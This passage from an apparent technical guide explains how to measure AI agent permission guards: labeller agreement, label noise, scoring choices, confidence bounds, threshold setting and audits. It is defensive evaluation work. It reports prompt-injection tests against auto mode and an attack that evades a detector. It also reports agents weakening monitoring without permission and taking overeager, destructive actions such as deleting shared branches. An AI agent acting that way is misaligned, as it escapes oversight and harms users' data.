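*Fleiss' kappa* measures agreement among three or more labellers. The observed agreement is the share of pairs of labellers who agree, averaged over all actions, and the expected agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each label. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three security experts label 200 requests as lawful or forbidden. All three agreed on 186. They split two to one on the other 14, so one of the three pairs of experts agreed on each. The observed agreement is (186 + 14/3)/200 = 0.953. The labels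 were divided about equally, so the expected agreement is 0.5 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.91.

Kappa means little unless the labellers work independently. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), a person checked a model's labels for the explanations that agents gave when a tool failed. In the first check, the person could see the model's labels and agreed with all 30, for a kappa of 1. In a check with the labels hidden, the person agreed with the model on 29 of 32 records, for a kappa of 0.85.

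### Turan's three reviewers

To measure agreement on his 125 agent actions, Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, which he calls moderate agreement.

| Pair | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Cautious and pragmatic | 0.42 |
| Pragmatic and compliance | 0.47 |
| Cautious and compliance | 0.71 |

The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe, so they disagreed on at least 42 about whether the action can run without approval. That limits their kappa on this question to 0.39. Turan's kappa of 0.42 must therefore cover all three of his labels (safe, needs approval, should be blocked), so it includes agreement about which dangerous actions are worst, a distinction that a guard doesn't need if it only allows or asks.

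The majority vote of the three matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time. He concludes that no guard can be scored against one objective truth.

Simulated reviewers are practical to run on a large test set to find actions on which reasonable policies disagree, but they don't measure how common each attitude is among real users. Turan gave his reviewers different attitudes, so some of the disagreement was there by design. Three real engineers on one team might agree more, or they might agree less because people get bored and misread commands.

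Models disagree even without assigned personalities. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons, and each pair gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the replies. The paper cites earlier work in which models disagreed less than people did on safety labels, which suggests that Turan's 0.52 could be too high as well as too low.

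### Agreement among people

In several recent studies, people labeled what agents did, and most of these studies report higher agreement than Turan. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risk, three people judged the safety of each of 84 actions. All three agreed on 70 and split two to one on 14, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76. For *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), a trained panel of experts marked the harmful steps in longer tasks and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82. Jing and colleagues' experts reached 0.91.

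These studies don't show that people agree more than models do. Their labellers worked from guidelines, and the panel in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* also had training and calibration sessions. *AURA-Eval* dropped eight samples because the scenario was ambiguous or more than one label was defensible, whereas Turan filled his set with ambiguous actions. A fair comparison would have people label Turan's 125 actions, and he lists this as future work.

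Small samples also make kappa uncertain. Two experts labelled 198 outputs from phone-operating agents for *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), and the 95% confidence interval for their kappa was 0.69 to 0.85. For the 40 borderline cases alone, the interval widened to 0.57 to 0.91.

People's risk ratings may differ by a lot when they disagree. For *AgentBoundary* (2026), people rated the risk of agents' tool calls from 0 to 3. Pairs of ratings matched exactly 91.5% of the time and came within one point 91.7% of the time, so nearly all the disagreements were of two or three points. When the same people rated how helpful the agent had been, their ratings matched exactly only 49.6% of the time.

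*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) has far more data, though on requests that combine images and text. Two people chose whether to allow, warn, review or refuse in 27,819 cases, and they agreed on 85.5%. Of the 4,032 disagreements, only 518 were between warning and review. In the others, at least one person chose to allow or refuse.

### Three causes and three remedies

Oesterling and colleagues separate three causes of disagreement. They studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people.

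- **Carelessness or misunderstanding.** The task was to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something offensive.
- **Unclear policy.** Sometimes the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The policy didn't specify whether that was good enough, so people decided for themselves.
- **Different values.** In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it. (Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age caused the difference.)

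For a guard, reviewers' values differ mostly in how much risk they tolerate. Any of the three causes could lead a reviewer to label the command that deletes the old remote branches "safe".

| Cause | Why the labeller chose "safe" | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Didn't notice that the branches were remote | Clearer instructions and a second reading |
| Unclear policy | Thought "old branches" included the shared ones | Rewrite the rule, then relabel |
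| Tolerance for risk | Knew they were shared, but expected colleagues to have copies | The policy's owner decides, or each team gets its own setting |

A remedy wastes effort if it doesn't address why the reviewers disagreed. For example, more training won't change the mind of a reviewer who understands the rule and thinks it too strict, and rewriting the rule won't help if a reviewer skimmed the command.

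To tell the causes apart, a team can return some actions to the queue unannounced a few weeks later. Labellers who contradict themselves were probably careless or unsure. The team can then clarify the rule and have everyone relabel the disputed actions. Any disagreements that remain are probably about tolerance. Oesterling and colleagues warn that unclear policy and differing values overlap, since clarifying a rule often means choosing whose view prevails.

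They also propose a way to find the causes of disagreement from the labels alone. Their method lists the concepts present in each text and fits simple rules that predict one person's labels, such as "unsafe if the reply asks a follow-up question about a harmful topic". Comparing two people's rules shows where the two disagree. As a test, they told a model to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. A guard's designers could use the same method with features such as "acts on a shared server" or "deletes files the agent didn't create", if each labeller has marked enough actions.

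Tolerance also varies within the same person. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) based permission decisions on scope, task and environment. How closely they watched the agent also depended on trust, time and fatigue.

### When a few wrong labels ruin the miss rate

When dangerous actions are rare, a small rate of labelling errors can greatly distort a guard's measured catch rate. Suppose a test set has 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and labellers wrongly mark 0.5% of the safe ones as dangerous. That adds about 50 actions to the 10, so about 60 are labelled dangerous. A guard that catches 9 of the 10 and blocks 0.4% of safe actions will block almost none of the extra 50, so it will appear to catch about 9 of 60, or 15%, instead of 90%.

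| Guard | Really catches | Safe actions blocked | Appears to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard above | 9 of 10 | 40 | 15% |
| A perfect guard | 10 of 10 | 0 | 17% |
| A guard that shares most of the labellers' mistakes | 9 of 10 | 80 | 82% |

The third guard blocks 40 of the 50 mislabelled actions, and every one of those blocks counts as correct under the labels. It's worse than the first guard but looks more than five times as good. This could easily happen if the same model labels the actions and runs the guard.

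Mislabelling dangerous actions as safe barely affects the measured false-block rate. If the labellers mark one of the ten dangerous actions as safe and the guard blocks it, the number of apparent false blocks rises by one, from about 40 to about 41.

The size of the effect depends on how common dangerous actions are. In a test set where half the actions are dangerous, the same 0.5% error would lower the apparent catch rate only from 90% to 89.6%. This is a good reason to measure misses on a separate set of carefully checked dangerous actions.

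With ordinary traffic, the team can recheck only the 60 actions labelled dangerous instead of relabelling all 10,000. The second labeller needs better evidence than the first had, such as the full session or a conversation with the user. If the second labeller repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 25 mislabelled actions remain among the 60, and the guard still appears to catch only 26% of dangerous actions. Rechecking only these 60 also misses any dangerous actions that the first labeller marked safe.

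### Where the labels come from

Past approvals are the easiest labels to get, and Trębacz and colleagues used them to measure friction. They are a fair measure of how much a guard annoys users, since those users did want to go ahead, but they are weaker evidence that the actions were safe.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that many approve agents' actions without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of an incident or a worrying practice, 70% often did this, compared with 43% of the rest, though people who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve more.

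Users' approvals also depend on what the agent tells them. In the user study for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants shared data 78.2% of the time when the agent wrongly presented it as necessary. If a team used those answers as labels, a guard that blocked 100 of these unnecessary requests would appear to make about 78 false blocks.

Researchers can also relabel cases after seeing the guard's decisions. According to OpenAI's footnote on prompt injection, mentioned earlier, researchers often agreed with the guard about the cases it let through. They may have been right, but rereading only the misses can raise the guard's catch rate and never lower it. Suppose a guard catches 90 of 100 attacks, and researchers decide that 6 of the 10 misses weren't serious. The catch rate rises to 90 of 94, or 96%. If they also reread the 90 catches, they might find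 9 that weren't serious either. The catch rate would then be 81 of 85, or 95%, almost the same, but they would also learn that the guard had blocked 9 of the 15 harmless cases. It's better to reread both groups with the guard's decision hidden.

### Labels from a fixed rule

Ji and colleagues tried to remove opinion from the labels in AmPermBench, the test on which auto mode had an 81.0% miss rate. They call the labels objective because a fixed rule about ticket number, owner and environment determines them. Of auto mode's 115 misses under this rule, 51 were the file edits that skipped its check, and 49 of those came from the tasks about deleting stored files.

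A fixed rule makes labels consistent, but people can choose different rules. One AmPermBench prompt includes the words "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", which Ji and colleagues count as permission to cancel the job. Anthropic instructs its guard to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, and not to take "clean up my branches" as permission for a batch deletion. A guard that follows Anthropic's instructions would therefore make some false blocks under Ji and colleagues' rule.

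Some of auto mode's 22 false blocks may be of this kind. But relabelling the set by Anthropic's policy wouldn't necessarily improve the guard's score, because it would also turn some of the 89 correct allows into misses. The 115 misses would remain, since those actions went beyond even the more generous reading.

*SteerBench-Work* (2026) avoids the problem by including signed or structured evidence that settles the question before the agent acts. In 56 of its 106 scenarios, the right decision is to proceed, so holding the action is a clear error.

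Applying a rule takes judgement too. Ji and colleagues' model and the person who checked it disagreed on 6 of 50 actions, for a reported kappa of 0.82. Ji and colleagues seem to have calculated this over four labels: safe and allowed, safe and blocked, unsafe and allowed, and unsafe and blocked. With the proportions in their full data, 88% agreement gives a kappa of 0.82 over those four labels, but about 0.76 over safe and unsafe alone. The second figure is more relevant because the record already shows whether the guard allowed an action.

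In three of the six disagreements, the agent changed authorised jobs by editing a file that listed them instead of running the proper command. The model and the person disagreed on whether this made the change unsafe, because the rule specified which jobs the agent could change but not how.

### Four ways to score

When several reviewers have labeled each action, a team can score the guard against the majority label, each reviewer's labels separately, the share of reviewers who object, or a ruling by whoever owns the policy. The choice can change which guard scores better.

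Here is an invented test of two guards on 1,000 actions. The three reviewers have the same attitudes as Turan's.

| Number of actions | Reviewers who call them dangerous | Permissive guard blocks | Wary guard blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 880 | None | 2 | 10 |
| 60 | Cautious | 5 | 48 |
| 40 | Cautious and compliance | 10 | 36 |
| 20 | All three | 18 | 19 |

If a false allow costs 10 and a false block costs 1, the total costs are:

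| Reference label | Permissive guard | Wary guard |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious reviewer | 872 | **180** |
| Compliance reviewer | 327 | **108** |
| Pragmatic reviewer | **37** | 104 |
| Majority | 327 | **108** |
| Share of reviewers | 412 | **131** |
| Owner who agrees with the pragmatic reviewer | **37** | 104 |

The wary guard does better under the majority label, and the permissive one does better under this owner's ruling. On the 900 actions where the reviewers agree, the guards are nearly equal, at 22 and 20. Almost all of the difference comes from the 100 disputed actions, so the test mostly measures whose tolerance each guard matches. If both guards return scores, the team should adjust each guard's threshold to the chosen labels before comparing the guards.

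**The majority label** is simple and removes isolated mistakes, but it depends on who is on the panel. If a second pragmatic reviewer replaced the compliance reviewer, the majority would call only 20 actions dangerous and the permissive guard would score best. Oesterling and colleagues found that majority voting also discards consistent minority views. For most of the demographic groups they studied, they identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe.

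A minority can also be right about the facts. If one labeller in five decodes a disguised command and sees that it deletes everything, the other four are wrong. The team should find out why someone dissented before outvoting them.

Scoring against each reviewer separately keeps the disagreement visible. In the example, the wary guard's cost is between 104 and 180, depending on which reviewer is right, while the permissive guard's is between 37 and 872. A team that doesn't yet know its users' tolerance may prefer the wary guard's narrower range.

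**Soft labels** mark each action with the share of reviewers who call it dangerous. If one of three does, the action counts as one third dangerous, so allowing it costs 10/3 and blocking it costs 2/3. Because these costs add up linearly, the total is the average of the scores from each reviewer's labels alone. This method uses all the labels, but it doesn't show that one reviewer would choose the other guard. With only three reviewers, the share is also coarse, since it can take only four values.

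**The owner's ruling** suits a guard whose job is to enforce a policy, because a company doesn't usually let a vote among labellers decide who may access its production database. The owner should rule before anyone sees the guards' results, and should also consider people who bear the losses but don't own the policy, such as a colleague whose branches are deleted.

For most teams, the best main score uses the owner's ruling, with the separate scores beside it for disputed actions. This requires keeping the original labels, as the reviewers who settled disputes for *AURA-Eval* did by recording their final labels separately. Discussion doesn't always confirm the majority label. Jing and colleagues' experts overturned it in three of the 14 split cases they discussed.

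Agreement between reviewers limits how well a guard can do only when the guard is scored against individual reviewers, though Turan treats it as a general limit. On the 84 actions in *AURA-Eval*, a guard that always gave the majority's answer would agree with the average reviewer 94% of the time. No guard could do better by that measure, but the same guard could still match an owner's ruling on all 84 actions.

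### The chance of harm and the share who object

A soft label is the share of reviewers who object to an action, which can be very different from the chance that the action does harm. It can therefore be a poor estimate of p in the rule for allowing, blocking or asking. The next table shows this with two invented actions and the running example's thresholds of 0.2% and 80%.

| Action | Chance of harm | Reviewers who would require approval | Decision from the chance of harm | Decision from the share |
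|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a shared test server at night | 0.01% | 20% | Allow | Review |
| Delete a folder that almost certainly has a backup | 1% | 100% | Review | Block |

All the reviewers want the agent to ask before it deletes the folder, but they may all put the chance of losing anything at 1%. If a guard treated their agreement on asking first as a 100% chance of harm, it would block a deletion that the user would probably have approved.

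The two numbers also depend on different evidence. Checking for the backup could reduce the 1% to zero, but it wouldn't settle an argument about whether agents should ever restart shared servers, because there the reviewers already know what will happen.

The rule can use either probability, as long as the cost matches it. If p is the chance that data will be lost, A is the cost of losing the data. If p is the chance that the owner would have required approval, A is the average cost of running such an action without approval. Suppose only 1 in 50 of those actions does harm, and the harm costs 500. Then A is 10, and the guard should allow actions when p is below 10%, rather than 0.2%. If a team trains a guard on approval labels but sets its thresholds from the full cost of the harm, the guard will ask far too often.

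### Writing the boundaries down

If unclear policy causes much of the disagreement, a more detailed policy should help both labellers and guards. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested this on guards. Beno has a commercial interest in the result because he works at Agent Approve, which sells a product built on such rules.

His dataset has 2,643 synthetic tool calls, labelled against 28 rules such as "permanently deletes data". It includes traps like dry runs, files moved to the trash, and deletions quoted in a note. The guards were mostly *decision models*, which take an action and a list of questions and return a probability for each answer without writing text. Each guard ran with two versions of the rules, one with only a one-sentence definition of each rule and one that added examples of what the rule does and doesn't cover.

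| Jev 1.14, one of the stronger models | Definitions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations caught | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 77 of 252 (30.6%) | 12 of 252 (4.8%) |

Examples improved the catch rate for all 23 models in this comparison and reduced false alarms per rule for 21. Moving a threshold can't improve both. When Beno replaced the commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions, the ten strongest models' catch rates changed by half a point or less, so these models weren't just matching names. Three strong models also kept most of the gain when he wrote the same boundaries as ordinary paragraphs.

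On 320 cases written later, the examples cut Jev's interruptions of harmless actions from 15 to 4 out of 60. With the examples, a weaker model, Clef Flash, caught more violations, but its interruptions rose from 3 to 7.

GPT-6 wrote the dataset's cases and labels, and Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled the cases from a written rulebook without seeing GPT-6's answers. No person labelled the dataset. The two models agreed on 99.9% of individual labels and on every label for 96.6% of the cases. A label could also be "unknown", for instance when a command didn't show whether a server belonged to the project, and Beno left those labels out of the scores.

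Claude and GPT-6 also wrote the examples, working from the same rulebook. Beno acknowledges that the examples spell out boundaries that the labellers used but the definitions left out. Much of the gain may come from telling the guards what the labellers already knew. Doing so is sensible, and the gain suggests that many of a guard's apparent errors are gaps in its instructions. The experiment doesn't test whether real users would put the boundaries in the same places.

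### Testing the same action with and without permission

Jing and colleagues' test checks whether a guard's decisions depend on authorisation. Each of their 50 scenarios describes one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts, two where it's lawful and two where it's forbidden. An employee's delegation might be active in one context and revoked in another, with the amount and recipient unchanged. A guard that blocks every refund because refunds are risky gets half of the contexts wrong, as does one that allows everything.

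Eight guard configurations were tested on 160 of the contexts, half of them lawful. Two judged all 160 correctly. Qwen3Guard, a model built to screen chat for harmful content, allowed every lawful request but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Three others each allowed 6 to 17 forbidden requests and refused 8 to 15 lawful ones.

Counting only the forbidden requests that got through can hide a broken guard. When Jing and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a structured explanation with each decision, it let none of the 80 forbidden requests through. But 58 of them were stopped only because the software couldn't read the model's answer, and 10 of the 80 lawful requests succeeded. Forcing the model to use the correct output format raised the number of successful lawful requests to 71, and still no forbidden requests got through.

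A second guard can also refuse lawful requests that the first would allow. In a larger set of requests, labeled by existing access-control software, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests. Requiring a second model's approval too stopped that request but blocked 171 lawful ones that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed. At the running example's error costs, the second model avoids a cost of 500 but adds 855, a net increase of 355.

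Anthropic faced the same trade-off while designing auto mode. It tried a version of the guard that read only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages. That version had the lowest miss rate of those Anthropic tried, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. If two test cases differ only in the user's message but require different decisions, this guard receives the same input for both and must get one wrong.

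These tests work best when the evidence of permission is explicit, which is why Jing and colleagues' experts agreed so often. Even so, two of the 200 contexts stayed unresolved under a stricter reading of who had issued an approval. A team could write a similar pair for the branch example, in which the same delete command follows either "delete the old branches on the server too" or "delete the old branches on my laptop". Labellers should find both easy to judge. The original request, "clean up old branches", could mean either, so the policy's owner has to decide how to interpret it.

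## How much test data is enough, and checking the guard in use

Even when everyone accepts the labels, a guard's measured miss rate would vary somewhat between test sets from the same source, because each set contains different dangerous actions. *Confidence bounds* show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one, which is often very far when errors are rare.

### What a clean test shows

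Suppose a guard catches all n dangerous actions in a test, and that the actions are independent, so that a miss on one makes a miss on another no more likely. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this clean result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n. If a guard misses none of 100 dangerous actions in a test, the test therefore shows only that it misses at most about 3% of such actions. Each miss in the test increases the number of actions needed to support the same claim.

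| Misses in the test | Actions needed to show a miss rate of at most 5% | Actions needed to show at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

Some common methods for calculating confidence intervals fail when a test finds no errors. In *BioFirewall* (2026), language models screened biological designs for hazards, and Claude Sonnet 5 raised no false alarms on the 63 harmless cases it judged. The paper gives a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.000, calculated with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws cases at random from the test results. Redrawing from 63 correct answers cannot produce a wrong one. The exact upper bound is 4.6%. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a test of prompt injection against coding agents, also reports no false positives for any model in any run, but it had only ten harmless samples, so the upper bound for each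 model is 26%.

### The 52 actions behind auto mode's miss rate

When a test does find errors, the *Clopper-Pearson* method gives the bounds. Its 95% interval excludes any true error rate that would produce at least as many errors as observed, or at most as many, less than 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's 17% miss rate on 52 real overeager actions corresponds to about nine misses, which gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 30% for the guard's true miss rate. Measuring a rate near 17% to within five percentage points would take about 217 actions.

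The first stage's miss rate of 6.6% lies between the rates for three misses (5.8%) and four (7.7%). Averaging several runs could explain this, though Anthropic doesn't mention doing so. The interval would still be wide, because repeated runs add no new actions. For three or four misses, its lower end is between 1% and 2% and its upper end is between 16% and 19%. This overlaps the interval for both stages together, but the second stage can only add misses, so the overlap doesn't mean that it might be harmless.

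### Ten runs of the same attack

In Trajectory Labs' July 2026 test of auto mode, none of the 720 attempts (72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten runs each) succeeded against any of three Claude models. The upper bound on each model's attack success rate depends on how much information repeat runs of a scenario add. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario and 9 is the number of extra runs per scenario.

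| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Effective number of attempts | Upper bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (runs are independent) | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 (all ten runs always agree) | 72 | 4% |

Results from another benchmark suggest that the correlation isn't zero. Schneier (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and 20.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, about 38% would have succeeded within 15. Some attacks work fairly often and others almost never do, so repeating an attack adds less information than trying a new one.

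The clean result also shows very little about the guard, because Anthropic reported a success rate of only 0.09% without it. If that figure covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a guard that did nothing would have had about a 14% chance of the same perfect score.

The bound also doesn't apply to attacks unlike those in the test. The scenarios had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models tested. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. Both findings can be true, because a test measures the average over its own scenarios and an attacker needs only one attack that works.

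### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A team can also use these bounds to set the guard's threshold, for example to be 95% confident that the guard misses at most 5% of dangerous actions.

1. Collect dangerous actions that played no part in building the guard, say 199 of them, and have the guard score each one.
2. Sort them from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Calculate the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for each possible number of misses. It is 4.5% for four misses in 199 and 5.2% for five, so the team can accept four.
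4. Set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and allow only actions that score below it.

*Conformal risk control* uses a simpler rule. It chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ cap

With 199 actions and a 5% cap, this rule accepts up to nine misses, since (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is exactly 5%. It allows more misses than the Clopper-Pearson version because its guarantee is weaker. If many teams each collected 199 actions and followed the rule, their guards' true miss rates would average at most 5%, but about 46% of the teams would have a guard with a true miss rate above 5%. An owner who has promised a cap for one particular guard needs the Clopper-Pearson version.

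In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. One model scores each proposed tap or keystroke, and actions above the threshold go to a second model, which recommends asking the user, rethinking or stopping. They say a 1% budget ensures that, on average, at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful. However, their formula divides the number of harmful actions that run by the number of all proposed actions, including those the guard held back. If the guard lets half of the actions run, up to 2% of those could be harmful. As with a cap on selective risk, a guard that allows everything can also meet the budget when dangerous actions are rare. Setting the threshold using dangerous actions alone, as in the steps above, avoids both problems.

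Some teams want to limit selective risk instead. For a guard that only allows or asks, this is the share of allowed actions that are dangerous. Limiting it takes more data. The miss rate can only rise as the threshold rises, but selective risk can go up or down, so a team that tries many thresholds may find one that looks safe by luck. To correct for this, teams usually divide the permitted chance of failure by the number of thresholds tried. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.2% of allowed actions are dangerous, a team that tries 10,000 thresholds needs at least 6,097 labelled actions below the chosen one, none of them dangerous. If the team chooses the threshold on other data and tests it only once, 1,497 are enough.

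### How often thresholds without a guarantee fail

Many teams skip the bound and choose the highest threshold that meets the limit on their labelled data. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (June 2026), Zhou and Wang tested this practice on a simulated detector. They chose its threshold using 200 labelled cases and measured its selective risk on 5,000 new ones. When they set the limit at 5% and chose the threshold without a bound, selective risk exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. The table covers the mildest setting, in which 10% of all cases were errors.

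| Error budget | Over budget, no bound | Coverage, no bound | Over budget, Clopper-Pearson | Coverage, Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 85% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% | 98% | 0% | 55% |
| 20% | 0% | 99% | 0% | 99% |

The 20% budget is easy to meet, because a detector that accepted every case would have an error rate of only about 10%. At 5%, the bound prevents failures mainly by leaving cases undecided, because almost nothing can be certified with only 200 cases. Zhou and Wang also count a trial as a failure if it exceeds the budget by any amount. In Messoudi and Mansar's tests of guard models, thresholds chosen this way also broke the limit about half the time, but by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

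On real data from detectors of faulty machines and AI-generated images, thresholds set without a bound exceeded their budgets in 20% to 68% of trials. Neither detector is a guard for agents, but the failures came from choosing a threshold because it did well on a small sample, and that problem applies to any score.

### What breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that live actions come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*, and it means that if the two sets were shuffled together, nobody could tell which set an action came from. Zhou and Wang deliberately broke the assumption by choosing thresholds on some groups of cases and testing them on others. Thresholds with a bound then went over budget in 9% to 30% of simulated trials, though the bound permits at most 10%. With the image detector at a 20% budget, the threshold always failed when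 the three hardest image generators were all new, and never failed when at most one of them was. Setting a separate threshold for each group and using the strictest one prevented most of these failures, but at a 10% budget it cut coverage in the simulation from 62% to 2%.

A guarantee for all actions together can also hide a high error rate on a dangerous minority, even when nothing has changed. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that change one field of an agent's tool call, such as the recipient of a payment. About 12% of the fields in its data named such a target. If all the errors fall on those fields, a 1% limit across all fields allows an error rate of about 8% on them. On one benchmark, a threshold with a 10% overall limit produced an overall error rate of 2.9% but allowed every attacked target field.

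They recommend a separate threshold for each kind of field, which requires enough examples of each. Fields holding passwords and other credentials were so rare that pooling six models gave only 91 examples, enough to certify a rate of about 3%. Certifying a rate of 1% would take about 300. A guard's designers will have the same difficulty with rare actions such as deletions in production.

The test cases may also not be independent. One session may contain 20 nearly identical delete commands, and counting them as 20 independent cases makes the bound too narrow. Feng and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping parts of the same session together when they split their data. Rahman and colleagues suggest using one randomly chosen field of each kind per session.

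An adaptive attacker will change the mix of cases on purpose. Rahman and colleagues' detector worked largely by spotting text copied from an untrusted source. When they removed the exact copies, a single threshold, set beforehand to let through at most 2% of attacks, let through 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Thresholds reset on the new attacks met the 2% limit again, but only by stopping or changing 84% of the harmless fields, because the detector could no longer distinguish them from attacks.

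### The outcomes nobody sees

In live use, a team doesn't automatically learn whether the guard was right. A blocked action never runs, so nobody sees whether it would have done harm. When the guard allows an action, the team learns of any harm only if someone notices it and traces it back to the agent. For example, if the guard lets the agent delete a branch holding work that its owner won't need for months, that decision may look correct until the owner goes looking for the work.

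The number of blocks is weak evidence that a guard is working. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and calls this evidence that the guard is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks." But if each session had 26 tool calls, all of them safe, the 0.4% false-block rate from Anthropic's own test would still produce a block in about 10% of sessions.

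A team can't rely on a second model alone to check a guard in use. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that their CorrectGuard models can rank a guard's decisions by how doubtful they are, but can't reliably estimate the guard's overall accuracy on live traffic. A team can use such a ranking to decide where to look for errors, but it needs a random sample of decisions to estimate how many errors there are.

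### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, people check some of the guard's decisions using better evidence than the guard had. They can look at what happened after an allowed action, and for a blocked one they can ask the user or run the command in a sandbox. Reviewers will dispute some labels, as they do in a test set.

Suppose a guard handles 100,000 actions in a month and blocks 500. The team audits a larger share of blocked actions and high-scoring actions, because it expects more of them to be dangerous. It then weights each audited action by the number of actions it represents, which is the size of its group divided by the number audited in that group.

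| Group | Actions | Audited | Weight | Dangerous actions found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 500 | 250 | 2 | 42 | 84 |
| Allowed, higher scores | 2,000 | 500 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Allowed, lower scores | 97,500 | 1,500 | 65 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated miss rate is 12/(84 + 12), or 12.5%. Without the weights it would be 3/45, or 6.7%, which is too low because the team audited half of the blocked actions but a much smaller share of the allowed ones. The audit also gives a false-block rate of about 0.4%, since roughly 416 of the 500 blocked actions were safe.

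The estimated miss rate is very uncertain. Finding no dangerous actions in a sample of 1,500 low-scored actions limits the dangerous share to about 0.2%, which is still 195 of the 97,500 low-scored actions. If there were 195, the miss rate would be 71%. To lower the limit from 195 dangerous actions to 20, the team would have to audit about 14,600 low-scored actions, which would take over 240 hours at a minute each. A monthly audit that includes 1,500 low-scored actions can measure false blocks and reveal a serious failure, such as a new kind of dangerous action that makes up 1 in 200 of the low scores, but it can't show that the miss rate is low.

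The number of actions to audit also depends on where the traffic comes from. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a model judged 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions from a public collection, but in none of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's staff. An auditor would need about 530 public sessions to expect ten such cases. The staff results are consistent with any rate up to 0.08%, so an auditor would need at least 12,000 staff sessions to expect ten.

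Audits can also correct a model's count. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used a classifier to label the security rules that users write for coding agents, and estimated that the agents' built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them. Two people then labelled a sample of 180 rules without seeing the classifier's labels. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, only 35% of the rules the classifier had counted as enforceable were correct, and it had missed none, so the true share is nearer 6%.

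### Two kinds of evidence from use

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. The gap held at every level of severity. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, so they weren't a random sample.

However, the share of flagged sessions that are seriously harmful can differ even when the two modes are equally safe. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 seriously harmful ones that the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the share is 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those are longer and contain more to flag, the share is 2.4%. The bias could also run the other way and hide part of a real benefit. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it graded, and with only 100 in each group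 the difference could easily be chance. Assigning users to a mode at random would settle the question. Grading a random sample of all sessions in each mode would remove the bias from flagging, but not the effect of users choosing riskier or safer work for one mode.

In the Apollo Research retest, the testers knew which actions were dangerous because they had planted the attacks themselves. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks it hadn't, and the unseen ones are the better test. On those, the guard caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. With these changes, a guard that started with a 12% miss rate on the unseen attacks would end at about 8%. A guard that started below about 4% would get worse, so a retest should include attacks the guard already catches.

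The result of the retest also depends on what counts as a miss. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a guard should step in when the agent introduces a risky change or when it runs or publishes that change. If a guard lets an agent write a secret into a file but blocks the push, it has missed the attack by the first standard but caught it by the second.

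### When to reset the threshold

A team should check the threshold again after any of these:

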